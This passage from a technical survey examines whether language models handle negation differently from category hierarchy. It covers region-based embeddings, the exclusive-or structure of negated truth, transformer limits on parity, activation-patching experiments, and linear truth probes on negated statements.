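$$\{v : c - o \le v \le c + o\}.$$

The inequality has to hold for every coordinate. With only two coordinates, four concepts might look like this.

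| Concept | Centre | Offset | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Bird | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Swimmer | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | 3 to 7 | 1 to 5 |
| Swimming bird | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

The bird box lies inside the animal box, and the overlap of birds and swimmers is another box. Suppose two animals that aren't birds are at $(1, 4)$ and $(5, 4)$. Any box that contains both also contains the point halfway between them, $(3, 4)$, which is the centre of the bird box. So no box can contain all the non-birds and exclude the birds. Four overlapping boxes could cover the non-birds, one on each side of the bird box, but with 400 coordinates instead of two, it would take 800.

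This applies to convex regions in general, not only boxes. Apart from the empty region and the whole space, only half-spaces are convex and have convex complements. Combining two different half-spaces with "and" and "not" can produce a region that isn't a half-space, so a family of convex regions that allows both operations without restriction can contain only one concept and its complement, besides the empty region and the whole space.

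Steps 3 and 4 are therefore secure, and step 1 is an empirical hypothesis. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) states Gärdenfors's version of step 1 for lexical categories, which are roughly the meanings of single words. "Not red" is a phrase, and speakers may understand it even if they have no single word for everything that isn't red. Convex word meanings therefore don't by themselves prevent anyone from understanding negation. The argument also needs step 2, which requires the meanings of phrases to have the same kind of shape as the meanings of words.

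### The price of adding "not"

Query2Box handles "and" and "or" but not negation. For "or", it keeps several boxes and combines their contents in the last step. Later knowledge-graph systems support negation, but each gives up another property to do so.

There is a general reason to expect this. "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)", so a system with an exact "and" and an exact "not" also has an exact "or". Ren and colleagues proved that if a method retrieves answers by their distance from a single query vector, the number of dimensions it needs to handle every possible "or" grows in proportion to the number of entities. With fewer dimensions, at least one of the three operations must be approximate or unavailable.

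Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, replace boxes with Beta distributions, which are curves over the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the height of the curve at $x$:

$$p(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}.$$

BetaE negates a concept by replacing $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the parameters of the concept's Beta distribution, with $1/\alpha$ and $1/\beta$. This turns a hump-shaped curve into a U-shaped one, so values that were likely become unlikely. Negating twice restores the original curve, which is correct in classical logic but not always in English, since "not unhappy" doesn't quite mean "happy".

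BetaE doesn't have the sharp boundary of a box, and "X" and "not X" can overlap. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Hu and Sun, 2021) points out that an entity's score for "not X" doesn't always fall when its score for "X" rises. In a simplified example where entities are single points and "bird" has $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$, the height of the "bird" curve is 2.11 at $x = 0.75$ and 1.73 at $x = 0.6$. The "not a bird" curve, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$, has heights of 0.47 and 0.44 at the same points. An entity at 0.75 therefore scores higher than one at 0.6 both as a bird and as a non-bird.

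Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each statement a truth value $x$ between 0 and 1 and its negation the value $1 - x$. The negation's value must then fall as the statement's value rises, but if "this is a bird" has a value of 0.5, "this is not a bird" still has the same value.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ConE*, represent a concept as several hundred ranges of directions, each on its own circle. If "bird" runs from 20° to 100° on one circle, "not a bird" is the remaining 280°. This complement is exact on a single circle, but "and" is harder to represent. If "fish" runs from 200° to 280°, "neither a bird nor a fish" consists of two separate ranges, and ConE can store only one per circle. It therefore uses a trained network to estimate intersections. On 8,000 random pairs, the overlap between the estimate and the true intersection averaged 61% of their combined area.

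ConE's complement is exact only when there is one circle, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as exact. With more circles, ConE takes the complement on each one separately, so an animal that falls within the bird range on one circle and outside it on another belongs to neither "bird" nor "not a bird". The same difficulty arises when birds are defined by feathers and eggs, because failing one condition is enough to make something a non-bird.

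On the dataset FB15k, ConE scored 49.8 on questions without negation and 14.8 on questions with it, where 100 would mean that every right answer was ranked first. BetaE scored 41.6 and 11.8. ConE also scored much higher on questions that ask for the overlap of two sets (64.4) than on those that ask for the members of one set that are not in another (17.9). The questions with and without negation have different answers, though, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of negation alone.

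Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter, in *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation*, keep their regions convex and change the meaning of "not". They use cones, which are regions that extend outward from the origin without end. The negation of a cone $X$ is its polar cone,

$$X^\circ = \{v : v \cdot w \le 0 \text{ for all } w \in X\},$$

which contains every vector at a right angle or more to everything in $X$. Let "bird" be the upper-left quarter of a plane and "swimmer" the upper-right quarter. "Not a bird" is then the lower-right quarter. A penguin lies on the upper vertical axis, where birds and swimmers meet, and a trout lies on the right-hand horizontal axis, where swimmers and non-birds meet. A point at $(1, 1)$ is a swimmer but belongs to neither "bird" nor "not a bird".

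Özçep and colleagues find such gaps useful because they can represent something that swims when nobody knows whether it is a bird. But with these gaps, "not" no longer divides everything into two groups. The cones must also line up with the axes, because cones at arbitrary angles break a basic law of logic. "A or B" has to be convex, so it includes whatever lies between A and B. If the cone for insects lay between those for birds and mammals, every insect would count as "a bird or a mammal" without being either.

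None of these systems is a language model. Their designers chose the shapes and operations, whereas a language model learns whatever helps it predict text. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds a complement operation into a language model's feed-forward layer, and reports that a search of later work found no earlier attempt to move these set operators there. The designed systems show that complements are awkward if every phrase must have the same format as a word. A language model can instead keep "bird" as it is and store a separate mark for polarity. It then needs no region for "not a bird", so step 2 of the argument fails. But it would still have to attach the mark to the right words and use it to reverse the answer, which leads to the exclusive-or problem.

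### Stored words and new sentences

Comparisons of hierarchy and negation are often uneven. Park and colleagues found right angles in the vectors of single words, whose meanings the model had learned during training. Most tests of negation use sentences, whose meanings the model has to put together as it reads. Negation may look harder only because combining the meanings of words is harder than recalling them.

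A fairer test at the level of words would compare hypernym pairs, such as "robin" and "bird", with opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". It would use the same model for both, words of similar frequency, pairs the method had not seen, and shuffled vectors as a control. But "cold" doesn't mean "not hot", so success would show only that the model represents opposites. Words with a negation in their definition have a similar limitation. Kornai defines "blind" as lacking sight, but a stone lacks sight and isn't blind, because the word applies only to things that would normally have sight.

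At the level of sentences, invented words would prevent the model from relying on stored facts:

| | What the model reads | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Mip is a dax. Every dax is a wug. | Is Mip a wug? | Yes |
| Negation | Mip is a dax. No dax is a wug. | Is Mip a wug? | No |

The two items have the same length and need the same number of steps. A model could still get both right by answering "no" whenever it sees the word "no", as Flan-T5 more or less did with negated sentences. Adding an irrelevant sentence such as "No fep is a wug" to some hierarchy items would expose this shortcut, because the right answer would still be "yes".

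Geiger and colleagues' MoNLI comes fairly close to this design. BERT did well on the half without "not" and far below chance on the half with it. The difficulty of combining words can't explain that gap, because both halves require a model to compare whole sentences. But MoNLI uses real words, so BERT could rely on stored knowledge that flowers are plants. Its negated half also tests hierarchy and negation together, so it measures how adding negation to hierarchy affects accuracy, not how the two compare separately. Kassner and Schütze's artificial language rules out stored facts by using invented subjects, but it contains no hierarchy. The objection is therefore strongest against comparisons between tidy word vectors and wrong answers to negated sentences, and much weaker against MoNLI.

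## Negation as the reversal of a truth value

A model that stores polarity separately from content has to combine the two to judge whether a sentence is true, and no weighted sum of them is always right. This is the main argument that negation requires a kind of computation that hierarchy mostly does not. The mathematics is sound, but the computation needed for a single "not" is small, and some current models clearly perform it.

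### Four sentences about Paris

Let the polarity $p$ be +1 for a sentence that affirms and −1 for one that negates. Let $b$ be +1 if the base proposition is true and −1 if it is false. The truth of the whole sentence, coded the same way, is the product

$$t = p \cdot b.$$

| Sentence | $p$ | $b$ | $t = p \cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) |
| Paris is in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
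| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) |

The product is an exclusive-or. A sentence is true if it contains "not" or has a true base proposition, but not both. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four cases to look for a representation of truth in the activations of small language models.

Suppose a weighted sum $\alpha p + \beta b + c$ were positive for both true sentences and negative for both false ones. Adding the scores of the true pair, and then those of the false pair, gives

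$$(\alpha+\beta+c) + (-\alpha-\beta+c) = 2c > 0, \qquad (\alpha-\beta+c) + (-\alpha+\beta+c) = 2c < 0.$$

Since $c$ can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works.

A weighted sum can classify three of the four sentences correctly. For example, $p + b - 1$ is positive only for "Paris is in France", so it misclassifies "Paris is not in Australia" as false. Flan-T5 made the same error when it classified almost every negated sentence as false. A sum that uses only $b$ gets two right, as would a model that ignores "not". These errors are what we would expect from a model that lacks the product, although other mechanisms could also produce them.

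To get all four right, the model has to compute a third quantity, and two neurons are enough:

$$p \cdot b = \max(0,\; p+b) + \max(0,\; -p-b) - 1.$$

For "Paris is not in Australia", $p + b = -2$, so the formula gives $0 + 2 - 1 = 1$. For either false sentence, $p + b = 0$, so the result is −1. The feed-forward blocks of current models use smoother functions than this maximum but can approximate it. Attention must first bring $p$ and $b$ to the same token position.

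### What hierarchy requires instead

Let $x_{\text{bird}}$ be 1 for a bird and 0 otherwise, and define $x_{\text{fish}}$ similarly. If birds and fish are the only animals, the sum

$$x_{\text{bird}} + x_{\text{fish}} - 0.5$$

is positive for every animal and negative for a hammer. Being a bird always counts in favour of being an animal, and by the same amount. With negation, a true base proposition makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false, so the effect of $b$ changes sign with $p$. In a weighted sum, changing $b$ from −1 to +1 always moves the score by $2\beta$.

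This contrast is less clear for whole sentences. Suppose the subject is either an animal ($s = +1$) or a tool ($s = -1$), and the sentence says that it is an animal ($c = +1$) or a tool ($c = -1$). The sentence is true when the two signs agree, so $b = s \cdot c$, which is another exclusive-or. Judging "A robin is an animal" therefore already requires a product, and a "not" adds one more factor:

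$$t = p \cdot s \cdot c.$$

A model doesn't need the product for hierarchy when it predicts the next word, because each candidate word has its own output vector and therefore its own weighted sum. The model can add a bird vector to the activation after "A robin is a", but after "A robin is not a" it has to subtract that vector, which means multiplying it by $p$. The structural argument is therefore stronger for completing sentences than for judging them true or false.

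Some tasks with negation don't require a product. A translator only has to preserve a sentence's polarity, whether or not the sentence is true. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that the models it tested preserved polarity almost perfectly in most languages. The exception was negated Chinese sentences, but the automatic check looked for words such as "not". In about 90% of the Chinese-to-English cases that failed the check, the model had used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". Subtracting a single negation direction from the activations still reversed the meaning in 68% of those cases. Polarity can evidently be present and affect the output even when the task doesn't require the model to multiply it by anything.

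### Stacked negations

With several negations, as in "It is not true that Paris is not in France", the truth value is

$$t = p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_k\, b.$$

Whether repeated negation reverses a truth value depends only on the parity of the number of negations, which is whether that number is odd or even. Computer scientists study parity on strings of 0s and 1s, where the task is to decide whether the number of 1s is odd. The task is an extreme case because changing any single symbol changes the answer.

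*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) connects parity with nested negation and proves two limits on transformers. (It also covers "hierarchical structure", by which it means nested brackets, not the "is a kind of" relation.) One proof assumes hard attention, in which each attention head copies from only the highest-scoring position. The proof fixes a small share of the symbols so that they attract the attention, which leaves the output dependent on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Changing any other symbol then changes the parity but not the output.

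Real models use soft attention, which averages over positions. Hahn proved that in these models, changing one of $n$ symbols shifts the final activation by at most a constant divided by $n$. As strings get longer, the activations for odd and even strings become so similar that the model can't confidently tell them apart. Hahn stresses that a transformer may still do well on short inputs, and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that is always right up to that length.

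Later constructions largely overcame the apparent impossibility of computing parity with a transformer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that computes parity perfectly, though it had to be given the length of the string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that the minimum number of layers is two. They also built a four-layer transformer that uses soft attention and reads from left to right, as language models do. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, far more than parity requires.

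Being able to represent a function is different from being able to learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty of learning parity by its average sensitivity. For a function $f$ with yes-or-no outputs, this is the number of symbols whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all strings $x$ of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x \#\{\, i : f(x) \ne f(x \text{ with symbol } i \text{ changed}) \,\}.$$

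Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$. The average sensitivity of majority, which is true when more than half the symbols are 1s, grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, and that of reading the first symbol is 1. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a function's sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, even a tiny random change to the parameters of any transformer that computes it will substantially change the transformer's predictions on long enough inputs. Training therefore has to find parameters within a very small region, and a solution slightly outside it may work on short strings but fail on longer ones.

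Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols and measured how much small changes to the parameters affected the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for the less sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theory describes only very long inputs, covers only models in which every token can attend to every other, and concerns the set of possible solutions, not the training process.

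Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured the share of parameter settings within fixed bounds that give the right answer on every string of length $n$. For majority in a simple one-layer model, this share shrinks like $1/(n \log n)$. For parity, it is exactly zero once $n$ exceeds the number of feed-forward neurons by more than one, because each additional 1 in the string must flip the output and a fixed number of neurons can produce only a limited number of flips.

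The theory predicts difficulty with long chains of negations, which people almost never write, but not with a single "not". If the model already has $p$ and $b$, the truth of a negated sentence depends on two inputs, so its average sensitivity is 2 however much text surrounds it. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn parity well when only a small, fixed number of inputs matter. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that models trained on such tasks also succeed on longer inputs, provided the number of relevant symbols is small enough and stays the same.

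Even for chains, writing out intermediate results removes most of the problem. If a model records the parity so far after each symbol, the next value depends only on that record and one new symbol. Hahn and Rofin found that models trained this way stayed robust to small parameter changes on strings of around 300 symbols.

Two negations already cause some errors, though not necessarily because of parity. "It" can refer to a car after "It's not true that Anna doesn't own a car", but not after "Anna doesn't own a car". *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) used contrasts like this to test whether models treat a double negation more like an affirmation than a single negation. All the models distinguished affirmation from single negation, but three had trouble telling double from single negation, and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B got the order backwards. The paper suggests the reason may be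 that double negations are rarer and more complex. Adding "in fact" made most models prefer the double negation to the single one, but it also made all of them prefer the single negation to the affirmation, so the test is sensitive to wording.

### A search for the product inside two models

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) looked for a product of two polarities inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, using a task that requires no knowledge of the world. Each prompt gives one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model answers T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false and U if it could be either. The right answer in this example is F, but it would be U if the claim were "John visited PlaceB".

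In their hypothesis, the model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, apart from any negation, and sets $m$ to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. It also multiplies the polarity of the assumption, $p_a$, by that of the claim, $p_c$, to get their relative polarity:

$$\rho = p_a \cdot p_c.$$

The answer is T when $m \cdot \rho$ is +1, F when it is −1 and U when it is 0. Two negated sentences about the same event therefore agree, just as two affirmative ones do.

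Doan and colleagues first gave the task to seven models. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | One assumption, same event | One assumption, different event | Three assumptions, one relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
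| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Four of the seven models scored below 60% when the events differed. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered T to nearly everything, so their scores are weak evidence of how they handle negation. OLMo 3 and Granite compared polarities well when the events matched, but often answered T or F when the correct answer was U. Their errors came mainly from using the product where it did not apply, rather than from computing it incorrectly.

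The successful models also used the right assumption. In Qwen3-8B, adding or removing "not" changed the difference between the scores of T and F 37 times as much in the relevant assumption as in an irrelevant one. In Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

To look inside the models, Doan and colleagues used a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. A base prompt supplies the activation and a source prompt supplies the replacement:

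$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + B B^{\top} (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of $B$ are 64 perpendicular directions, and $B B^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. For each quantity in the hypothesis, they trained $B$ so that the exchange changed the answer as predicted, while the language model stayed fixed. They then tested $B$ on events not used in training.

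When the base prompt affirms an event in both the assumption and the claim, the answer is T. If the source prompt negates only its assumption, its relative polarity is −1, and importing that value should change the answer to F. If the source negates both sentences, its relative polarity is +1 and the answer should stay T, even though both individual polarities differ from the base. A set of directions that held only one of the polarities would fail on the second source. The table gives the lowest percentage, among such checks, of answers that changed or stayed as predicted. The researchers made the exchanges at the last token of the claim and at the token after "Answer:", where the model gives its answer.

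| Quantity exchanged | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Whether the events match | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |

The individual polarities are easiest to isolate at the end of the claim and hard to isolate at the answer, while relative polarity is present at both positions. Models that multiply the polarities and then mostly use the product would produce this pattern. Scrambling the relative-polarity directions lowered accuracy by 50–64 percentage points more than scrambling the same number of random directions, so the models depend on whatever information those directions carry.

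Another experiment started from prompts with the answer U and imported a match from one source and a relative polarity from another. Qwen3-8B then gave the predicted answer in 98.5% of cases when that answer was T and 92.3% when it was F, compared with less than 3% when the researchers imported only one of the two quantities. For Phi-4 Mini, the rates were 92.3% and 62.8%, compared with at most 12.5% with only one.

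### What the exchanges leave open

When the events match, a relative polarity of +1 always means the answer is T, and −1 means it is F. The near-perfect scores for relative polarity could therefore come from directions that encode the model's decision instead of a comparison of polarities. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between the two. The model must have combined the two polarities somewhere to reach the right decision, but the experiment doesn't show how.

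The results for unmatched events add to this doubt. When the source prompt had no matching event, importing its relative polarity into a matched prompt correctly reversed the answer more than 99% of the time if the two values differed. But when the values were the same, the answer stayed the same, as it should have, in only 0.1–13.5% of cases. The training may partly explain this. In every training pair with an unmatched source and a matched base, the relative polarities were opposite, so $B$ could have learned to reverse the answer for every unmatched source.

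The same directions worked for other forms of negation, including "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", which contains no negation word. Exchanges from "did not" to these forms succeeded at least 98% of the time. This is unsurprising if the directions represent the final decision, because that decision could look the same however the model reached it. The individual polarities are a better test of whether the model treats the forms alike, and they transferred less well. In Phi-4 Mini, the score for the claim's polarity was 60% with "failed to".

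Doan and colleagues also tested natural sentences from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for testing inference. They found 155 sets of four pairs in which adding or removing negation changes the answer in the way their hypothesis describes. Qwen3-8B answered 80% of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 55% of the sets; for Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 55% and 18%. Exchanging relative polarity at the answer token still moved the preference between T and F in the predicted direction in 84–95% of cases. Importing a match into a prompt with the answer U worked in only about 65% of cases. Doan and colleagues suggest that recognising matching events may be a bottleneck in natural text, which fits the failures of OLMo 3 and Granite on the artificial task.

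The hypothesis is also too simple for much of ordinary negation. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the two sentences have different subjects, so the hypothesis predicts U. The same problem arises when negation is combined with hierarchy. "The children are not holding plants" makes "The children are holding flowers" false, although the objects differ. To handle MoNLI, the model would need to count hypernyms as matches and account for their direction. The study also covers only short English sentences with at most one relevant assumption, and examines the internals of only two models.

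### Exclusive-ors with no obvious use

Language models may compute exclusive-ors quite freely, which would weaken the structural argument. In a 2024 debate about truth probes, one researcher suggested that when two properties can be read linearly from a model's activations, their exclusive-or often can be too. Another researcher thought this absurd and ran experiments on LLaMA-2-13B to refute it, but the results supported the claim.

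The experiments used statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on the activation at the final full stop could tell, almost without error, whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their exclusive-or). No ordinary prediction seems to need this combination. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe did no better than the 75% that a simple "or" achieves, so the exclusive-or must come from something the model learned, and not just from the large number of dimensions. The effect did not appear in an independent experiment on a different model with product reviews, where the name and the sentiment could each be read with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%.

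One proposed explanation is interference. Suppose a model represents a property $a = \pm 1$ along the vector $v$ when another property $c$ is +1, and along a slightly different vector $v'$ when $c$ is −1. Its contribution to the activation is then

$$a \cdot \frac{v + v'}{2} + a\,c \cdot \frac{v - v'}{2}.$$

The last term contains the product $a\,c$, although the model does not need it. Another explanation is that negation requires an exclusive-or with "not", so a model might compute this for many properties and use only some of the results.

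*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a network can make exclusive-ors available while learning something else. Newgas trained a small network to compute "and" for every pair of its 100 inputs, only three of which were on at a time. Each neuron's weight for each input ended up close to one of two values, such as 0.1 or −0.25, in no obvious pattern. So for any pair of inputs there are four kinds of neuron, which respond roughly as follows if we ignore the other inputs.

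| Inputs that are on | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newgas points out that a weighted sum of the four columns can produce any function of the two inputs. Multiplying the two middle columns by 6.67 and the last by −13.33 gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the exclusive-or. Reading the first input alone takes weights of 4, 2.67, −4 and −2.67. The larger weights for the exclusive-or magnify the noise from the other 98 inputs, so it can still be read, but less clearly. In LLaMA-2-13B, too, the activations varied much less along the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" than along either property.

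This complicates the evidence from probes, because an affirmative sentence has the same truth value as its base proposition. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could have learned to detect either one. In the LLaMA-2-13B experiments, truth probes transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob" but poorly from affirmative to negated statements. That fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that a truth direction independent of polarity becomes prominent only in the middle layers.

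A probe may be able to read the product even if the model can make little use of it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a probe can separate two groups of activations even when the gap between them is tiny, and that such a gap may be too small for the next layer to build on. Completing "A robin is not a" also requires more than one exclusive-or, because "not" has to change the scores of many candidate words in different ways.

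The proof therefore still holds, but it rules out only a model that can do nothing with $p$ and $b$ except add them. Because today's models can compute the product, a structural explanation of their errors has to show that they compute it for the wrong content, or too weakly to outweigh other influences on the answer.

Wording also affects performance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared questions that use "incorrect" or "invalid" with matching ones that use "not correct" or "not valid". Both versions require the same reversal, but 29 models averaged 52.3% on the first and 33.6% on the second, and 25 of them did better with the prefix. The paper attributes the gap to the ambiguity of "Is it not correct that...?", since people often use such questions to invite agreement. A model that read the question that way would answer as if the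 "not" were absent, even if it could compute the exclusive-or perfectly.

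## What probes show about negated sentences

To judge whether a negated sentence is true, a model has to combine the sentence's polarity with the truth of its base proposition. Linear probes can test whether a model's activations contain each of these, and whether they contain the truth of the whole sentence. Researchers came to these questions while trying to detect false statements from a model's activations, when their early probes failed on sentences with "not".

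### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The probes also did well on topics missing from their training data, which suggested that the model had a general representation of truth. But nearly all the statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracies in percent. For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

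| Layer (of 60) | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a property that merely correlates with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected that particular property would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. A probe that detected the truth of the base proposition, about as accurately as these probes classified affirmative facts, would score just under 20%. The actual scores lie in between, so the first property can't be the whole explanation, and the probes were probably relying partly on the base proposition.

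The researchers also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no true-or-false labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe whose output $P$ makes this quantity small:

$$\big(P(x^+) + P(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(P(x^+), P(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term favours probabilities that add up to 1, since exactly one of the two statements is true. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. A probe that detects truth would satisfy both terms, but so would one that detects the word "not". At LLaMA-30B's last layer, the trained probe had learned to detect polarity. It gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and it told true from false with only 55% accuracy.

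### The fact and the "not" without their product

A probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even if the activations contain information about whether the negated ones are true. To find out, one has to train a probe on both kinds. Singh, Goel and colleagues did this in *Probing Negation in Language Models* for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two models of the same type as BERT, using the facts that Kassner and Schütze had negated. They averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens.

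Linear probes can test whether a model registers the word "not" at all. One trained on only 500 examples could tell negated from affirmative sentences with 98% accuracy, even at the last layer. With three random characters in place of "not", the same probe's accuracy fell to 50%, so it wasn't just detecting longer sentences. Another probe was tested on BERTNOT, a version of BERT fine-tuned to change its answers under negation. It scored 98% on "not" and 81% when "actually" replaced "not", so it must have been partly detecting inserted adverbs. In a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found that a single direction roughly separates phrases with and without "not" by layer 11.

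Truth gave a different result. The table shows accuracies for RoBERTa in percent, with 7,000 training statements of each kind used.

| Probe | Trained on | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Affirmative | 82 | 23 |
| Linear | Negated | 21 | 81 |
| Linear | Both | 68 | 66 |
| Nonlinear | Affirmative | 85 | 19 |
| Nonlinear | Both | 85 | 85 |

The first two rows are almost mirror images, as they would be if both probes detected the truth of the base proposition and one of them reversed it. If activations contain only polarity and base truth, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, and the probe in the third row scored less. The nonlinear probe in the last row did much better, but it can compute the exclusive-or of polarity and base truth itself, so its success doesn't show that RoBERTa had done so. RoBERTa therefore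 seems to have represented polarity and base truth but not their exclusive-or, at least in a form that a linear probe could read.

Yet RoBERTa could compute a similar exclusive-or. Singh and colleagues joined pairs of sentences, such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO." The sentences in a pair contradict each other when exactly one contains "not". A linear probe recognised contradictions with 94% accuracy on the last layer, compared with 55% on the starting vectors. So the model combined two cues visible in the text, but apparently didn't combine a visible cue with a fact it had to retrieve. Averaging over tokens may exaggerate this failure, because it would dilute a truth value stored at one position.

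Singh and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives models inconsistent evidence about "not". "America" can complete both "The boy was born in ___" and "The boy was not born in ___" if the sentences are about different boys, but sentences about Einstein almost always refer to the same person. A model therefore has to learn that "not" should change the answer mainly when the subject stays the same. Probes on finished models can't test this hypothesis about training.

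### Two directions for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) negated two sets of simple statements, one about the locations of cities and one about the meanings of Spanish words. The negated statements helped them separate truth from probability. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned was 0.85, but for the negated versions it was −0.63. For Spanish words, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detected only probability would therefore tend to get negated sentences wrong.

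Marks and Tegmark then looked at how true and false statements separated in LLaMA-2-13B's activations. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations contained both truth and a second property, which might be how closely the city and the country are associated. This association agrees with truth in affirmative statements and disagrees with it in negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds of statement about cities should therefore stop it from relying on association. Probes trained this way did generalise better, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words.

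Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-3-8B at the final full stop, in layer 12, for affirmative and negated statements on six topics. In terms of a statement's truth $t$ and polarity $p$, each +1 or −1, their approximation is

$$a \approx \mu + t\, v_G + t\,p\, v_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. Moving from false to true means moving along $v_G$, the general truth direction, whatever the polarity. Along $v_P$, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, the movement reverses when the statement contains "not".

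The name of the second direction is a little misleading. Because $t = p \cdot b$, where $b$ is the truth of the base proposition, and $p^2$ is always 1, the product $t\,p$ is simply $b$. The formula therefore becomes

$$a \approx \mu + t\, v_G + b\, v_P.$$

So $v_P$ tracks whether Paris is in France, even in a sentence that denies it. It doesn't mark whether a sentence contains "not". Any constant effect of "not" is part of $\mu$, which the researchers subtracted before classifying statements.

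They estimated both directions with one topic held out, then used each to classify statements on that topic. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to zero accuracy on negated ones, as expected if it tracks whether the statement would be true without the negation. The same pair of directions appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along the general direction.

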